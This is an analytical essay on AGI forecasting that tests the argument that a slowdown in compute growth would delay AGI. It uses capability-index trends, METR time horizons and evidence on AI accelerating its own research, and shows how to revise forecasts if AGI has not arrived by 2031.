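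*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, made a similar prediction. It estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that this share is now more than half, but the slowdown hasn't appeared in the ECI. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The slowdown could still come by the end of 2027. Ord's estimate was for one early recipe, which researchers have presumably improved since, so it may fit the earlier methods better than the current ones.

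Returns are probably lower on tasks without checkable answers. In November 2026 METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The ECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so its slope could stay high while progress towards AGI stalled on other tasks.

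Making models answer without writing out their working is one way to separate the effect of a bigger or better network from that of longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it has nearly saturated their tasks. But being several years ahead of the forecast suggests that recent gains don't come only from letting models think for longer.

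### What METR's time horizons can still show

ECI points can be converted to time horizons, which are easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² = 0.85). In their fit, the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 or so ECI points, so a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of just under four months. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, or a little over four months. Converting Astra's ECI score in the same way gives a time horizon of about 36 hours, though this extends the fit well past the models used to make it.

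The original task suite is too easy to measure such models directly. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 the best models were completing some of the hardest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% range) | 80% time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
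| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the last two models, the 50% time horizon doubled while the 80% time horizon hardly changed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The 80% figure is safer for fitting a slope because it depends on shorter tasks that the suite covers well.

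A forecaster who compares 2026 with 2030 should use only models measured on the same version of METR's task suite, because a change of tasks could look like a change in progress. When METR revised the suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another update in November. It adds much longer tasks, but some of their lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

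Critics doubt that the measure reflects real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These objections mostly concern the level of the time horizon, and its growth rate could still be informative if the tasks are equally artificial every year.

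In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also challenges the growth rate. He argues that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve. But if the gap persists, a steady slope on benchmarks will be of little use for predicting when AI can do most cognitive work.

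### Natural experiments

Compute and algorithms usually improve together, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where one changes without the other. The pause in record-sized data centres between July 2026 and October 2027 may be such a case. Models trained in that period should appear between early 2027 and spring 2028. At the recent pace, the top ECI score would rise about 17 points over those 15 months. If training compute stayed constant while algorithms improved 6x a year, it would rise about 9 points. The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives nearly the same figure, because laboratories could still run more experiments elsewhere.

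A gain of about 9 points would be good evidence for premise 3, since construction schedules have nothing to do with how well the models are working. A gain of 17 would be harder to interpret, because developers might have shown that they can do without larger runs, or they might have linked several sites and trained for longer. One record model wouldn't be enough to decide between the two outcomes because of the margin of error. Epoch's 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

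A second comparison comes from DeepSeek, a laboratory with less compute. It trained V3.2-Exp with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and the model scored 145 on the ECI against Grok 4's 147. A line through those two results would rise about one point per tenfold increase in compute, but V3.2-Exp came out over two months later, and DeepSeek could draw on what the leading laboratories had already shown to work.

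The time lag is more informative. OpenAI's o3 passed DeepSeek's score about five months before DeepSeek reached it, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If compute determines how fast the leading models improve, that lag should shrink when the leaders slow down, because followers could keep copying what already exists. If a laboratory with a hundredth of the leaders' compute took first place on the ECI and stayed there, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

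GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 differ mainly in scale, and OpenAI trained neither to reason at length. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about catch-up puts GPT-4.5 at roughly ten times that. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher, but it also benefited from two years of other improvements, so scale alone probably contributed less than 11 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 supports a slope of around 9 points per tenfold increase in compute much better than one of 20–25.

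### What to look for in 2028–2030

A slope calculated from one or two models would be weak evidence. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that didn't contain one. Even if a similar method detected 90% of real slowdowns, the same false-alarm rate would give its alarms a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4.

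The thresholds below therefore use the average ECI gain over two years, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. Compute growth should be measured for the largest training runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, which leaves a year for new compute to affect released models.

| Growth in training compute | ECI gain a year | Doubling time of time horizons | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
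| Below 2x a year | Below 8 points | Over 7 months | Capability slows with compute, as premise 3 says |
| Below 2x a year | 8–12 points | 4.5–7 months | Algorithms make up for part of the slowdown |
| Below 2x a year | Above 12 points | Under 4.5 months | Strong evidence against premise 3 |
| Above 4x a year | Below 7 points | Over 8 months | Returns to compute are failing first |
| Above 4x a year | Above 7 points | Under 8 months | Premise 3 remains untested |

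If compute grows exactly 2x a year, the boundaries at 8 and 12 points a year correspond to slopes of about 27 and 40 points per tenfold increase. Under the proportional rule, the slope would stay near 20. If algorithms improved 6x a year on their own, it would rise to about 34. The table omits compute growth between 2x and 4x because the two predictions are too close together. At 3x, for example, the proportional rule gives about 10 points a year, and algorithms improving on their own give about 12.

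If compute almost stopped growing, the slope would become meaningless, because dividing even a small gain by nearly zero gives a huge number. The yearly gain would then be the better test. With no growth in training or experimental compute, the proportional rule predicts no lasting gain, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate converts to about 7 ECI points a year.

If developers still keep their training runs secret, a forecaster can use the total compute of the leading laboratories instead. This is also closer to what Whitfill and colleagues modelled. Total compute and the largest runs may grow at different rates, so she should first calculate the growth rate of total compute for 2024–2026 and compare later years with that.

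## Checking whether AI speeds up its own development

The exception in premise 4 requires AI to do enough research to make up for slower growth in compute and staff. The mechanism is a loop in which a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the next model more capable and therefore more helpful. The loop can slow down because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and some of the work still has to wait for people.

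### How much help would be enough

Under the proportional rule, Todd's slowdown would cut capability progress to about 37% of its present pace. The table shows what happens if AI then speeds up all progress by a constant factor, on top of the help it already gave in 2026.

| Extra speed-up from AI | Pace relative to 2026 | Time to make what is now two years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5.4 years |
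| 1.5x | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 2x | 74% | 2.7 years |
| 2.7x | 100% | 2 years |

AI therefore doesn't have to cause runaway improvement to rescue the forecast. Doubling the pace would remove most of the delay.

At first, however, AI would mainly speed up improvements in algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimate supply just over half of current progress. To make up for slower growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast as they do now. If the shortage of compute also slowed algorithmic progress to 37% of its present rate, AI would have to speed it up about fourfold from that slower rate. The speedup needed depends mostly on how much research relies on experiments.

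### Why faster coding does less for research

If AI makes one part of a job faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of time that part used to take and s is its speed-up. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it five times as fast. Research labour then speeds up by 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5x. Even instant coding would give only 1.7x.

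The effect on capability is smaller again. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding | 5x |
| Research labour, if coding was 40% of it | 1.5x |
| Algorithmic progress, if it rises with the square root of labour | 1.2x |
| Capability growth, if algorithms supply just over half of it | 1.1x |

If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the rate of capability growth would require algorithmic progress to be about 2.8 times as fast. On these assumptions, that takes eight times as much research labour, so AI would have to take over at least seven-eighths of what researchers used to spend their time on.

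According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing more code. This bottleneck may disappear if AI learns to review code too, but the next one may be harder to remove.

### The dispute over research compute

In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If compute for experiments stops growing, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers might leave most of them waiting for results.

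Economists describe this with a formula for research output R in terms of labour L and experimental compute E:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ says how well one can replace the other. The table gives the increase in output when labour multiplies and experimental compute stays fixed.

| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Badly (ρ = −1) | 1.8x | 2.0x |
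| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2x | 10x |
| Well (ρ = ½) | 4.3x | 30x |

In the first row, output can at most double, however many researchers the laboratory adds. Skeptics reply that better researchers design better experiments and get more out of each one. They also say that extra researchers have never become useless in any other science, but that record isn't much help because none of those sciences multiplied its researchers a hundredfold with the same equipment.

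The data don't settle whether AI speeds up its own development. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

OpenAI has published something close to a simple version of such a test, which asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from 18 November, the median answers were 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Losing 30% of compute should reduce a team's output by at most 30%, so the first answer suggests that agents raise output by no more than about 1.4x. In the moderate case above, the two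 answers are consistent if compute has a weight of about 0.6 in research and staff about 0.4, and the agents then add roughly 23% to output. That is well short of a doubling, although the estimate is calculated from hypothetical questions put to about a hundred people, who use the agents every day.

Even with plenty of compute, AI research would face other limits. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some steps in an experiment have to happen in sequence. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

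The effect of automation then depends on how quickly the technology for coordinating researchers improves. If it keeps up with their growing numbers, the usual models of the loop still apply. If it lags somewhat, progress accelerates more slowly than those models predict. If it lags further, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continued acceleration. Progress in the second and third cases would still be fast enough to make the prediction of a long delay wrong if the one-off increase were large. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

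### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

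The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research labour would speed up by only 1.35x. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but supervision takes time. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

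Anthropic reported in September that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That is compatible with METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's capability scores, because AI may have caused only part of the speed-up. If it caused three-quarters of the increase, for example, its contribution would be about 1.7x. A year of data is also too short to call the change sustained.

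OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

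The November update shows how far the intern is from being reliable:

| Research task at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

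Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026) notes that these gains may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that researchers credited people with all the central pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

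The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its mid-2026 update, one of its forecasters estimated current uplift at 2x, with a lower bound of about 1.04x, and expected the part above 1 to double every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20x. At that rate, going from 2x to 20x would take just over four doublings, or 21 months. The starting point matters less than the doubling time. He based the doubling time partly on Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months.

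Surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The trend in survey answers could still be useful if staff always exaggerate by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

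### What outsiders find

Researchers outside the companies have tested whether agents can do a whole research project, so far with poor results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave frontier agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

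The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both had more than half of their budget for model use left at the end, so they weren't short of resources. This evidence comes from only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

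Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids the problem of taste by measuring performance. Agents must discover a training technique that works as well as one from a recent human paper that the models haven't seen. In the first version, the human technique let a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best agents achieved 15% of its gain. This result covers only one technique, and agents may do better on others.

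Agents do much better on narrower tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But METR (2026) warned in July that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human baseline or have one that covers at most 40 hours of work, and that they often use problems simpler than those at the frontier.

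The failures are strong evidence against the idea that AI could already replace a research staff. They are weaker evidence against the idea that AI speeds up research, because people at a laboratory can choose the direction and let agents do the rest. METR similarly said in its May review that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to calculate whether AI could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute. Its condition, slightly simplified, is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

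- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional gain in research productivity from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

The paper sets the first number at 1 because it assumes that efficiency and research effort both grow about 3x a year. It sets the third at 6.5. Each ECI point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive. At 14 points a year, that would compound to about a sevenfold annual increase in research productivity.

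The recent productivity gain per ECI point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported a 4x productivity gain from a more recent model. A 4x gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper argues that even this is too high, because the 4x is probably an overestimate and covers only the human part of research. It also predicts that the gain per point will increase as models improve.

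The answer is sensitive to the inputs, as this table shows:

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Product if efficiency grows 3x a year | Product if efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4x | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A product of 0.3 to 0.6 seems more plausible for now than the one in the last cell, which may suggest that the loop could already sustain itself. The last cell uses an estimate, also cited in the paper, that efficiency improves 10x a year. Its inputs are inconsistent, because with the paper's own slope, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year by itself. That is about all of recent progress, which would leave no contribution from compute.

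The exception in premise 4 requires less than this condition does. After the slowdown, compute would still be growing about 1.5x a year, so AI only has to make up the difference for long enough to reach AGI.

### Acceleration or just more code?

Activity inside the laboratories has risen sharply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The typical OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November update, puts the growth of OpenAI's own version of the ECI at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch's since late 2024. The two rates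 cover different models and periods, so the small difference between them may mean nothing. New algorithms also take months to reach a finished model, and much of the increase in agent use is too recent to have had its effect.

OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The number of experiments per researcher is a better measure, and it reached a record in August. But researchers also had more compute by then, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from the coding agents.

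Two observations would be much more informative. The first is capability growth that holds steady while compute growth slows, which can't happen under the proportional rule unless something else speeds up. The second is faster gains in algorithmic efficiency without faster growth in research compute. If efficiency went from improving 3x a year to 5x under those conditions, AI would be the obvious explanation. Research compute has to include the compute that runs AI agents as well as the compute used for experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so counting only experiments would miss a large new input.

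Outsiders can't yet make the second observation because the laboratories don't publish the necessary figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI.

Compute prices give a weaker clue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists rising prices as one sign to expect if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. But an ordinary shortage would raise prices too.

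Even a real acceleration might not lead to AGI if it stays confined to tasks with checkable answers. It could also come in spurts. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential speed, for instance, AI can double the program's speed only once. An acceleration that lasts two years should therefore count as much stronger evidence than a jump between two models.

### Thresholds for 2028 and 2030

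The speed-up below is relative to the ECI's pace in 2024–2026, adjusted for changes in compute growth. An outside assessor with access to company data, as METR had at Anthropic, should estimate it. The boundaries are judgements based on the calculations above.

| Measure | Date | Low | Undecided | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in capability growth attributable to AI | End of 2028 | Below 1.3x | 1.3–2x | Above 2x |
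| Speed-up in capability growth attributable to AI | End of 2030 | Below 1.5x | 1.5–2.5x | Above 2.5x |
| Agents' best gain on new InnovationEval tasks, relative to the human technique | End of 2028 | Below 50% | 50–100% | Above 100% |
| Unseen research projects that agents complete to the original authors' satisfaction | End of 2030 | Below 20% | 20–60% | Above 60% |

A speed-up above 2x in 2028, sustained for two years, would weaken the prediction of a long delay even before compute growth slows. It would also make AGI within the window more likely, so forecasters should move probability from the late dates to the window and the years just after it. If the speed-up is below 1.3x, AI would have little time to become good enough at speeding up its own development before compute growth slows, though it could still do so by 2030.

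The result matters more by the end of 2030. If compute growth has slowed and the speed-up is below 1.5x, progress that took two years in 2026 would take more than three and a half, and AI would not yet be making up for the slower compute growth. If the speed-up is between 1.5x and 2.5x, the delay would be short. Above 2.5x, AI would have replaced nearly all the missing growth, and there would be little reason to expect a fall in the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already.

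Once compute growth slows, it will be hard to tell how much AI is speeding up its own development. Under the proportional rule, compute growth of 1.5x a year should raise the ECI by about 5 points a year. If it rose by 10 instead, AI might have doubled the pace, or human researchers' progress on algorithms might never have depended on compute as much as the rule assumes. Either way, the delay so far would be equally short. But AI's contribution would probably keep growing as models improved, whereas human researchers will become scarcer, so the two explanations imply different rates of progress for the rest of the 2030s.

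Whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 target is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI will judge the result and missing the target by a year would be consistent with almost any view. The two outside tests are more useful because the laboratories don't grade them. If a company says it has an automated researcher while agents still reach less than half the human gain on InnovationEval, it has probably automated the easier parts of research, and the remaining parts will limit how much its research can speed up.

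## Revising an AGI forecast if compute growth slows first

Suppose it is January 2031. Compute is growing about 1.5x a year, AI isn't making up for the slowdown, and nobody has built AGI. A forecaster who accepted the scaling-window argument in 2026 must now decide how much to revise her dates. She can first remove the probability she gave to years that have passed, then reset the hazard rate, reconsider whether scaling can produce AGI at all, and ask why compute growth slowed.

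She needs a forecast to start from, and those available in late 2026 disagree widely.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its dates the most during the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, as they reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

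The main reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the yearly rise in the company's capability scores had increased from about 15 points to about 29. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, which works out to a speed-up of about 1.7x from AI alone. The public version leaves out the evidence METR used to rule out faster growth in training compute, so outsiders can't check an important part of the case. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

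The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, dates the panel's survey to April and May 2026, before the METR report. Lee contrasts the survey with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to arrive | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Todd) | October 2026 | Transformative AI | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036 |
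| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weak version | 2026 | AI that passes four set tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, full version | July 2026 | AI that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

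Some people who accept the scaling-window argument also think AGI is likely by 2040 even if it doesn't arrive within the window. They expect another ten years of better chips and algorithms to be enough.

Recent experience favors the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. His own forecasts were also too low, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But people who accurately forecast the next 18 months of benchmark scores can still be wrong about AGI, especially if the conditions behind that progress are about to change.

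### Removing the years that have passed

Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one and 30% to everything else. He doesn't give the fast scenario an exact end date, so this example assumes that it runs to the end of 2030, that the medium scenario covers 2031–2035, and that "transformative AI" means AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2031, the forecaster rules out the fast scenario. The other two were equally likely, so each rises to 50%.

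The forecaster gave her most likely scenario, AGI by the end of 2030, a 40% probability. Ruling it out raises her probability of AGI in 2031–2035 from 30% to 50% and lowers her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 70% to 50%. Neither change reflects any new information about compute.

The date assumption has a modest effect. If the fast scenario ended in 2029, a year of the medium scenario would also have passed. Assuming a constant hazard rate for the medium scenario from 2030 to 2035, she would be left with about a 44% chance of AGI in 2031–2035.

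The size of the fast scenario hardly matters by 2031, although it gets most of the attention in 2026. The split between the other two scenarios matters much more. With 45% on the medium scenario and 15% on the rest, the revised probability would be 75%, and reversing those numbers would make it 25%. Todd's odds are rough, so the 50% is very uncertain.

Forecasts with explicit dates are easier to update. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These numbers imply a hazard rate of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year after that, so Halstead, unlike Todd, had committed to a falling hazard rate. If January 2030 came without an automated coder, Halstead's numbers would imply a 50% chance of one arriving in the next five years.

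If AGI had not arrived by 2031, a forecast concentrated on 2027 would be of little use. Nearly all its probability would have been on years already past, and the small remainder would depend on guesses nobody had thought much about. The forecaster would do better to find out why the forecast failed than to rescale the remaining probability.

### Resetting the hazard rate

The next step is to adjust for slower progress. Suppose the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at each further order of magnitude of compute. When compute growth drops from 3x to 1.5x a year, the yearly probability of AGI then falls by a factor of

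log 3 / log 1.5 ≈ 2.7.

But algorithms also improve, so she should probably use effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3x a year, effective compute used to grow 9x a year and now grows 4.5x. In orders of magnitude, that is a drop from 0.95 to 0.65 a year, and the probability falls by a factor of only

log 9 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5.

If algorithmic progress slows to 1.5x a year along with compute, the factor is 2.7 again. The same slowdown in chips could therefore delay AGI somewhat or a lot, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. 80,000 Hours expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress "correspondingly", which supports the larger factor. By 2031 the forecaster could replace this guess with the yearly capability gains since the slowdown.

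She should check whether her starting forecast already includes the slowdown. Todd's medium scenario does, since he describes it as what happens when progress starts to slow after 2029. Dividing his 50% by 1.5 or 2.7 would count the slowdown twice. This adjustment is for forecasts that assumed the old growth rates would continue.

The assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely to bring AGI is also questionable, because it needs an upper limit and nobody knows where to put one. If AGI is equally likely anywhere within the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, the chance of reaching it in the first year is 9.5% at the old pace and 3.5% if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow. Raising the limit to 20 orders of magnitude halves both figures, though the slowdown still cuts the chance by the same proportion.

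It also ignores what AI can already do. Someone who has watched AI take over most office work by 2031 shouldn't spread her probability as widely as someone who has watched it fail at the same kinds of work for five years. The table shows the chance of AGI in 2031–2035 under three views of how far away it is:

| Effective compute still needed, in orders of magnitude | Old pace | Compute slows, algorithms don't | Both slow |
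|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 10 | 48% | 33% | 18% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 2 to 6 | 69% | 32% | 0% |

In the second row, AGI is close. Slower chip growth alone delays it but doesn't push it past 2035, and even if everything slows, AGI by then remains more likely than not. In the third row, AGI is at least two orders of magnitude away, and five years of slow progress isn't enough. The forecaster's estimate of the remaining distance can therefore matter more than the growth rate. The probabilities are exactly 100% and 0% because these ranges have sharp edges, which a more careful forecaster would blur.

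The approach may also use the wrong measure of progress. Todd notes that AI might need years of real-world data from broad deployment to learn some tasks. If data collection is what limits progress, slower chip growth will reduce the hazard rate less than either factor suggests. But then the hazard rate must also have been lower than she thought while compute was growing quickly.

### Revising belief in scaling

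The years without AGI are also evidence about what AGI requires. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the forecaster thinks it equally likely that scaling is enough and that AGI needs a new idea. If scaling is enough, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 70%. If AGI needs a new idea, the chance is 3% a year, or about 11% over the four years.

Four years without AGI had a probability of 30% under the first hypothesis and 89% under the second. Her belief that scaling is enough should therefore fall to

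0.30 / (0.30 + 0.89) ≈ 25%.

The revision is larger for people who were more confident about the date. If she had thought the scaling hypothesis implied a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, her belief in the hypothesis would fall to 10%. If she had thought it implied a 50% chance, her belief would fall only to 36%.

The next table combines this change with the slower growth from the previous step. It assumes a constant hazard rate of 26% a year if scaling is enough and growth continues, which gives the 70% over four years. For simplicity, the chance of finding a new idea stays at 3% a year in every case.

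| Situation | AGI within one year | AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 14% | 46% |
| Start of 2031, no slowdown | 9% | 30% |
| Start of 2031, compute slows, algorithms don't | 7% | 27% |
| Start of 2031, both slow | 5% | 21% |

Most of the fall in the five-year chance comes from AGI's failure to arrive, which lowers it by 16 percentage points before the forecaster accounts for the slowdown. The slowdown then lowers it by at most nine more. Her estimate of the hazard rate would fall by more than a third even if the world never ran short of chips. So a lower estimate in 2031 wouldn't by itself support premise 4, which says that slower growth in compute and research makes the rate fall.

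A slowdown would probably also make new ideas harder to find, since researchers need compute to test them. If the 3% fell by a factor of 2.7 as well, the chance in the last row would drop from 21% to 15%.

The calculation assumes that compute grew quickly until the end of 2030. If growth in compute and algorithmic progress had both slowed at the end of 2028, fast growth wouldn't have lasted the full four years, and the scaling hypothesis would have implied a 56% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 instead of 70%. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, the forecaster's belief in scaling would fall only to 33%. An early chip shortage would therefore make the absence of AGI weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

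What AI can do in 2030 may matter more than the absence of AGI. Suppose the best systems by then complete month-long projects in most kinds of office work, and the forecaster thinks this is four times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. Her belief in scaling would rise from 25% back to about 58%. Even if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slowed, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would be about 31% instead of 21%. She should use evidence from real projects where she can, because benchmarks alone could make AGI look closer than it is if Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real research tasks.

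Forecasters with a simulation can combine these steps by discarding every simulated future that doesn't match what happened. The AI Futures Project did this in November 2026 with METR's estimate of a 1.7x speed-up from AI. In the matching simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in the other matching ones.

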